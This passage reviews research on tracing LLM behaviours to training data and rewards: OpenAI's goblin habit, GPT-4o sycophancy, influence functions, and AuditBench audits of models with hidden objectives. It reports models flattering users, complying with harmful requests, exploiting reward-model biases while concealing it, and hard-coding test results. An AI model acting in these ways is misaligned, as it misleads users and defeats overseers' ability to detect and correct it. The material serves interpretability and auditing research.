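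Mentions rose further with GPT-5.4. A second analysis found that Nerdy, one of the personalities ChatGPT's users can choose for the model, produced 2.5% of all responses but 66.7% of the mentions of "goblin". An average Nerdy response therefore contained about 78 times as many mentions as an average response without it. This alone did not show that training was involved, because the model had instructions to use language playfully when Nerdy was selected, and people who choose such a personality may also talk more about fantasy games.

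OpenAI then examined the rewards, using its coding agent, Codex, to compare outputs from reinforcement learning that contained "goblin" or "gremlin" with outputs for the same task that did not. The reward signal designed to encourage the Nerdy personality stood out. It tended to score the outputs with creature words higher in 76.2% of the datasets OpenAI examined. Because both outputs answered the same task, differences in what users ask about cannot explain this result.

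The Nerdy reward applied only when the model had the Nerdy instructions, but the model mentioned goblins in other conversations too. OpenAI tracked these mentions during training, both with and without the instructions, and found that the two rates rose by nearly the same proportion. The formula for the ideal policy would not predict this, because it treats each prompt separately, so the reward changes only the answers to prompts where it applies. A real network uses the same weights for all prompts, so a habit learned in one setting can appear in another.

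OpenAI also proposed a loop that could carry the habit from one model to the next. Developers reuse some of a model's outputs as training examples for later models, and these can include rewarded outputs that mention goblins. A search of the examples used for GPT-5.5 found many that contained "goblin" or "gremlin". It also identified mentions of raccoons, trolls, ogres and pigeons as related habits, but most uses of "frog" were legitimate.

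### What the goblin evidence establishes

| What OpenAI measured | What OpenAI inferred |
|---|---|
| The Nerdy reward usually favoured outputs with creature words | The reward made the habit more common |
| Mentions rose together with and without the Nerdy instructions | The habit spread from Nerdy training to other conversations |
| GPT-5.5's examples for imitation contained many creature words | Reusing outputs strengthened the habit |

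The first inference is the best supported. The reward was used in training and tended to favour answers that mention goblins, and the calculation for "Great question!" showed that even a small bonus can turn a rare phrase into a habit. But the 76.2% is a share of datasets, and OpenAI does not give the size of the bonus. Answers that mention goblins may also be more playful in other ways, and the reward was meant to favour playfulness. Replacing "goblin" with a plainer word and scoring the answer again would show whether the word itself raised the score.

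The parallel rise is consistent with the behaviour spreading from Nerdy training, but any other reward that applied in both settings could have caused it. The evidence for the loop is similarly inconclusive. GPT-5.5 never launched with the Nerdy personality, yet it mentioned creatures more than GPT-5.4 did. The loop would produce such an increase, but OpenAI does not report how much of the increase came from the reused outputs.

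OpenAI does not report repeating the training without the Nerdy reward, which would have been the most direct test. Mentions fell after it retired the personality in March 2026, but this only removed the playful instructions from ChatGPT and did not change the trained model. For later training, OpenAI both removed the reward and filtered out data with creature words, so if the next model stopped mentioning goblins, it would be unclear which change had worked. GPT-5.5 had started training before OpenAI found the cause, so the company added an instruction against the habit for Codex.

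The whole investigation relied on counting words, comparing scores and searching text. OpenAI does not report examining the model's internal activity. These simpler methods worked well because "goblin" is easy to search for and OpenAI could compare the scores from each reward signal separately. They would be harder to apply to a habit like excessive agreement, which no single word identifies.

An experiment in Goodfire's *Predictive Data Debugging*, which presents the method of Bhalla and colleagues, shows that preference data can have this kind of effect. Researchers added mentions of goblins to some of the answers in a preference dataset. After training, the model mentioned goblins in about half of its responses, in unrelated contexts. The method identified the problem in the data, and the researchers removed the habit. The experiment makes OpenAI's explanation more plausible, but it is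 not evidence about what happened in OpenAI's own training.

### The GPT-4o update

The GPT-4o update of April 2025 was harder to explain because it changed several things at once. The updated model flattered users, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and encouraged impulsive actions. OpenAI completed the release on 25 April and began withdrawing it three days later.

In *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, OpenAI first explained the problem by saying it had focused too much on short-term feedback. Its longer account of 2 May was more cautious. The GPT‑4o update had combined several changes, including to how the model used user feedback, memory and recent data, and each had looked beneficial on its own. OpenAI believed that together they weakened the main reward signal, which had been holding sycophancy in check. It thought the new signal from thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings had probably added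 to the problem, since users sometimes favour agreeable answers. Memory made sycophancy worse in some cases, but OpenAI had no evidence of a broad effect.

A simple example shows how such a shift could happen. Suppose the main signal scores a flattering answer 1 point lower than a frank one, and the user-feedback signal scores it 3 points higher. If user feedback makes up 20% of the total reward, the flattering answer is 0.2 points behind. If it makes up 30%, the flattering answer is 0.2 points ahead. If the model starts out equally likely to give either answer and the KL penalty weight is 0.1, the share of flattering answers that maximises the training objective rises from 12% to 88%, even though neither signal's scores have changed.

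Withdrawing the update showed that something in it caused the behaviour, but not which part. Testing every combination of just three changes would take eight training runs, and OpenAI does not report having done this. Its view that the reward signals were the cause is reasonable but unconfirmed, because it has not published their separate effects.

OpenAI's standard evaluations before release had also found no serious problem, and the small group of users who tried the update seemed to like it. Some expert testers said the model "felt" slightly off, but OpenAI had no specific test for sycophancy and decided to trust the users' response. That response was weak evidence of safety, because people who enjoy flattery will rate a flattering model highly.

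Research on open models gives further reason not to assume that preferences are to blame. *Don't Blame The Preferences* (2026) reports that preference data was not consistently more sycophantic than the examples used for imitation. *Locating Sycophancy Across Training Stages in Open Language Models* (Yao, Parihar and colleagues, 2026) found that giving in when a user objects was largely absent from base models but present at every later stage tested.

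### Estimating the effect of one preference pair

For a dataset of 100,000 preference pairs, retraining the model without each pair in turn would take 100,000 runs. An influence function estimates the results of those runs from a single trained model.

It starts by asking how the model's weights would change if one training example counted slightly more. Let ∇ℓᵢ be the slope of the loss on example i with respect to the weights, which gives the direction in which training on that example pushes them. Let H be the curvature of the average training loss, which measures how strongly the rest of the data resists a push. The developer also chooses a quantity f to explain, such as the loss on a set of reference pairs with good labels. The influence of example i on f is

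influence = −∇f · H⁻¹ · ∇ℓᵢ.

A positive value means giving the example more weight would raise f. Removing one of n examples changes its weight by −1/n, so f should change by about −influence / n.

For example, suppose a reward model has one adjustable number, the points it adds for the longer answer. Raters chose the longer answer in half of its 1,000 training pairs, so the best value is zero. A developer who suspects a bias towards length takes f to be the loss on a pair where the shorter answer won. The slope of f is 0.5. For a training pair where the longer answer won, the slope of the loss is −0.5 and the curvature is 0.25. The influence is −0.5 × (−0.5) / 0.25 = 1, so removing one such pair should lower f by 1/1,000, or 0.001.

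| Pairs removed in which the longer answer won | Estimated fall in f | Fall in f after retraining |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.001 | 0.001 |
| 100 | 0.100 | 0.105 |
| 500 | 0.500 | 0.693 |

The estimate is very good for small changes to the data and gets worse as more of the data is removed. Its usefulness also depends on the chosen f. If the reference pairs don't capture the behaviour, even an accurate estimate will identify the causes of something else.

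The curvature takes the most computation because H has a row and a column for every weight. In *Understanding Impact of Human Feedback via Influence Functions*, Min, Lee and colleagues (2025) trained a reward model with 42 million adjustable weights, so H would have about 1.8 quadrillion entries. To avoid computing H, they used an approximation that needs only products between slopes, and they compressed each pair's slopes from 160 megabytes to 256 kilobytes. Processing 100,000 pairs took 11.1 hours, and calculating the influence took another 92 seconds. An earlier method without the compression took 28.8 hours.

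The method was tested on 15,000 pairs from HH-RLHF in which some labels had been deliberately reversed. In one version, 6.56% of the labels were reversed to favour longer answers, and in another, 4.17% were reversed to favour sycophantic ones. The influence scores separated altered from unaltered pairs with an AUC of 0.80 for length and 0.71 for sycophancy, where 0.5 is chance. Other statistical methods scored about 0.6. GPT-4o, asked which answer was more helpful, found fewer of the altered pairs than the influence scores did at the same rate of false alarms.

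As few as 50 reference pairs gave good results, but they had to resemble the training data. The AUC fell to 0.62 when the reference pairs came from a different dataset.

Min and colleagues then applied the method to the original labels. People checked the 100 pairs with the most harmful estimated influence and judged 47 to be mislabelled, compared with 13 of 100 random pairs. The method is therefore good for deciding which labels to check first, but poor for deleting pairs automatically, because people judged the label correct in 38 of the 100 pairs with the most harmful estimated influence.

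Reversing the labels of the flagged pairs and retraining also improved accuracy on the reference pairs. This check is weaker than it seems, because the researchers had used the reference pairs to decide which labels to reverse.

Fein and Aranguiz-Dias (2025), in *Influence Functions for Preference Dataset Pruning*, tested their retrained models on separate data and found a much smaller effect. They used about 8,500 pairs of short summaries and a 1-billion-parameter language model. Removing the 10% of pairs with the worst estimated influence raised accuracy by 1.5%, which was not statistically significant on 1,000 test pairs. A simpler method that ignores curvature was better at finding helpful pairs. Accuracy fell to chance when they removed the 30% of pairs this method ranked as most helpful, but only to about 56% when they used influence functions to choose the pairs. To save computation,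 they left out the posts being summarised, so a reward model could not learn whether a summary was faithful.

### Checking the cause by retraining

When researchers reverse labels, they already know the cause of the resulting behaviour. Goodfire's *Probe-Based Data Attribution* (Xiao and Aranguri, 2026) studied a behaviour that nobody had introduced on purpose. The open model OLMo 2 7B refused certain harmful requests before DPO, but afterwards it often complied if the request came with an instruction about style or format, such as a word limit.

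Their method compares directions in the model's internal activity. For 150 prompts of this kind, they subtracted the activity on the old refusal from the activity on the new, compliant answer, then averaged the differences to get a direction for the change in behaviour. For each of the 378,000 preference pairs, they also subtracted the rejected answer's activity from the chosen answer's. They treated the pairs whose directions were closest to that of the behaviour change as its possible causes. In the top-ranked pairs, the chosen answer complied with a harmful request and the rejected one refused.

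They then changed the data and repeated the DPO training from the same starting model, measuring compliance on 120 prompts from real conversations.

| Change to the preference data | Fall in harmful responses |
|---|---|
| Remove the 30,000 top-ranked pairs | 63% |
| Reverse the labels of those pairs | 78% |
| Remove the data from four of the 20 models that wrote the answers | 84% |

The goblin investigation lacked this kind of evidence. The evidence also shows that a cause can be large and spread widely through the dataset, since removing 8% of the data still left more than a third of the behaviour. Reversing labels reduced the behaviour more, but it also adds new evidence to the training data, as in the relabelling experiment by Movva and colleagues. The result for the four models suggests that developers may sometimes find it more useful to trace a behaviour to a source of data than to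 individual pairs.

Once Xiao and Aranguri had built the direction, ranking the whole dataset cost about $30 in computing time, compared with about $320 for a method based on influence functions and about $500 for a language-model judge. When they removed 30,000 pairs, their method reduced harmful responses more than either alternative did, but both alternatives did better at the smallest number of removals they tried.

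Ai2, which develops OLMo, points out that researchers could trace such problems to individual pairs because it publishes the preferred and rejected answers. Outsiders can't do this for a model whose preference data is secret. Finding the cause does not always make a problem fixable. Bhalla and colleagues traced invented web links to a group of pairs about sensitive topics, but changing the data and training only partly reduced the problem. They also could not fully remove the flattery about physics.

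Some behaviours may not come from a small set of training examples. Rosser and Lee, in *Data filtering works a lot worse than you would expect*, studied imitation training rather than preference training, using 25,000 examples and a later OLMo model. They first tested their methods on a mixture of 6,000 ordinary conversations and 6,000 examples of risky financial advice, which make a model misbehave more broadly. They used each method to choose 6,000 examples to remove before retraining.

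| How the examples were chosen | Share of the risky examples removed | Misaligned answers after retraining |
|---|---|---|
| No removal | 0% | 18.7% |
| At random | 50.3% | 13.9% |
| Influence functions | 70.8% | 12.2% |
| Change in internal activity | 67.6% | 6.1% |
| Classifier on internal activity | 76.4% | 2.7% |
| Language-model judge | 97.3% | 0.0% |

All the methods beat random removal, though influence functions only slightly. Influence functions removed more of the risky examples than the method based on changes in activity but left twice as many misaligned answers, so removing more of the bad data did not always reduce its effect further.

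Rosser and Lee then applied the methods to seven behaviours that appeared after ordinary training, such as using bold text, presenting both sides of an issue and telling users that their feelings are valid. Removing the top 10% or 25% of examples was generally no better than removing the same number at random, and the only clear exception was refusing harmful requests. Fewer than 0.2% of the examples mentioned valid feelings or concerns, yet removing 10% of the data did not make the model say "your feelings are valid" less often.

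The most likely explanation is that the model already had most of these behaviours. Training only on programming problems also brought them out, apart from refusal, which suggests that almost any examples of an assistant at work can trigger a set of assistant-like habits. Rosser and Lee offer this as their best guess. They used a small sample of the data and trained only a limited set of added weights, so full training might give different results. Still, a developer who removes every example of a habit should measure whether the model still shows it.

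### An audit with a known answer

Another way to test investigators is to give them a model with a hidden objective. In 2025, Marks and colleagues at Anthropic trained a model to exploit the biases of reward models and to conceal that it was doing so. They then asked four teams who did not know the objective to investigate the model. *AuditBench* (Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues, 2026) reports that three of the teams found the objective.

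The model had dozens of odd habits, such as putting chocolate into every recipe and asking for tips. Investigators had to find the single motive behind them all, which is harder than describing the habits. In *Introspection Adapters*, Shenoy, Yang and colleagues (2026) trained a small set of added weights that makes a model report what it has learned, and tested it on an open copy of the audited model. In answers to 100 general questions, the copy reported 16 of its 52 behaviours with the added weights and 2 without them. It never reported the motive, which was to please reward models.

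SAEs were among the tools used in the original audit, and inspecting active features helped teams identify the objective. Anthropic's *Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026) gives a more modest account of why such tools worked: partly, they helped auditors trace the odd behaviour to the training data that caused it.

Anthropic therefore repeated the test with a version of Claude Haiku 3.5 and gave the auditor no access to that data. The auditor found the hidden motive in 12–15% of attempts when it had the tool that translates internal activity into text, and in less than 3% when it didn't, even with other interpretability tools. An investigator who has the training data is in a much better position than one who has only the model.

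Developers have their own training data, and Anthropic gives one example of using it with descriptions of a model's internal activity to investigate a fault that was not deliberately planted. An early version of Claude Opus 4.6 sometimes replied to English questions in other languages. The descriptions helped researchers find training data that Anthropic says caused this. The company's short account does not describe retraining the model to test that explanation.

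### Which tools help an investigator

Testing a single model can't establish which auditing tools work in general, so Sheshadri and colleagues built 56 models. Each is a version of Llama 3.3 70B with one of 14 hidden behaviours, such as flattery, deferring to users who are wrong, or a secret loyalty to a country. Half of the models learned their behaviour from example conversations and half from documents describing it. All of them were also trained, either weakly or strongly, not to confess to it.

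The investigator was another language model, Claude Haiku 4.5. It could always chat with the target, and in most runs it had one extra tool. At the end of each run it made ten guesses, and the run counted as a success if any of them matched the hidden behaviour.

| Extra tool | Success rate |
|---|---|
| None | 35.5% |
| Many varied texts for the target to continue, without chat formatting | 58.0% |
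| Many varied prompts that make the target write the user's next message | 53.2% |
| Many varied openings that the target's answer has to start with | 51.6% |
| Transcripts from an automated auditing tool, Petri | 30.9% |
| Steering the target's internal activity towards honesty | 22.3% |

The three best tools all used a second language model to generate many prompts and collect the results, without examining the network's internals. When the investigator had to write the prompts itself, the same techniques were no better than ordinary chat.

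Tools that examine or change internal activity raised the average success rate from 40.2% to 46.9% on the easiest targets, which had learned from documents and had the weaker training against confessing. On targets with the stronger training, these tools lowered the rate by 3.5 to 3.8 percentage points. SAEs gave little benefit for any type of target. In one case they raised detection of a hidden opposition to AI regulation from 1 run in 16 to 8 in 16, but three other tools detected it in 14 or 15 runs.

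The investigator often missed the fault even when it had the right evidence. For a model that cheated on programming problems by hard-coding the expected test results, the SAE showed features about the input and output formats of programming contests, but the investigator asked only general questions about puzzles and code and missed the cheating. With the honesty tool, targets often reported faults they did not have, and the investigator wasted effort on these. A stronger investigator might make better use of the same tools, so the ranking may not hold for current models.

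Shenoy and colleagues report that their self-reporting method succeeds 59% of the time on AuditBench, against 53% for the next best tool. The real advantage may be much smaller, since Sheshadri and colleagues report 58.0% for their best tool. Training the method requires hundreds of models with known behaviours.

All these figures measure how often an investigator can name a behaviour. AuditBench does not test whether the investigator can identify the reward or examples that produced it, so success on the benchmark gets an investigator only as far as OpenAI had got when it noticed the goblins.

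### Whether planted behaviours resemble natural ones

Researchers who deliberately train a behaviour into a model know what caused it, but their method may also make the cause unusually easy to find. They typically train a finished model further on data about one subject, which can leave a clear trace in its internal activity. A habit that nobody planted, such as mentioning goblins, develops alongside many other changes.

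Szablewski, Konar-Steenberg and colleagues (2026), in *The Model Organism Lottery*, measured how much this matters. They trained 61 models of about 1 billion parameters, each to have one of three harmless quirks: believing false facts about baking cakes, favouring Italian food, or bringing up submarines in military discussions. Some models learned the quirk through extra training at the end. For others, the researchers changed part of OLMo's original preference data and repeated its DPO stage, so that the models learned the quirk along with everything else in that stage. They adjusted the training so that models with the same quirk showed it about equally often.

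They then applied several interpretability tools, including an activation oracle, a language model trained to answer questions about another model's activity. An investigator using the oracle identified the quirk in 41.1% of cases on average across the trained models, but in only 10.8% when the quirk came from the normal DPO stage. Models from that stage were also among the hardest to interpret by steering their activity, although a third tool gave a different result for the Italian-food quirk. SAEs produced so little valid signal that the researchers left them out of the main comparison.

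Tests on planted behaviours therefore probably overstate how well these tools would work on a side effect of real preference training. How much they overstate it is uncertain, because the models were very small and the ranking of training methods changed with the quirk, the tool and the base model. Quirks that models learned by imitating another model that had them were also hard to find, with an average of 16.3%. Building a difficult test through imitation takes fewer resources than repeating a whole stage of training.

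Planted behaviours can also be too weak. *Uncovering Hidden Behaviours in Language Models via Limited-Parameter Finetuning* (2026) checked 13 AuditBench models against criteria set in advance. Only seven showed their documented behaviour in more than half of the situations meant to trigger it, and clearly more often than the ordinary Qwen3-14B. This does not directly undermine the main AuditBench results, which come from larger Llama models that all showed their behaviour more than the original model did. But when an investigator finds nothing, researchers should check that the model actually shows the planted behaviour.

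OLMo 2's compliance after DPO came from ordinary training and is easy to measure. But nobody knows which preference pairs caused it, so researchers can test a proposed cause only by changing the data and retraining the model.
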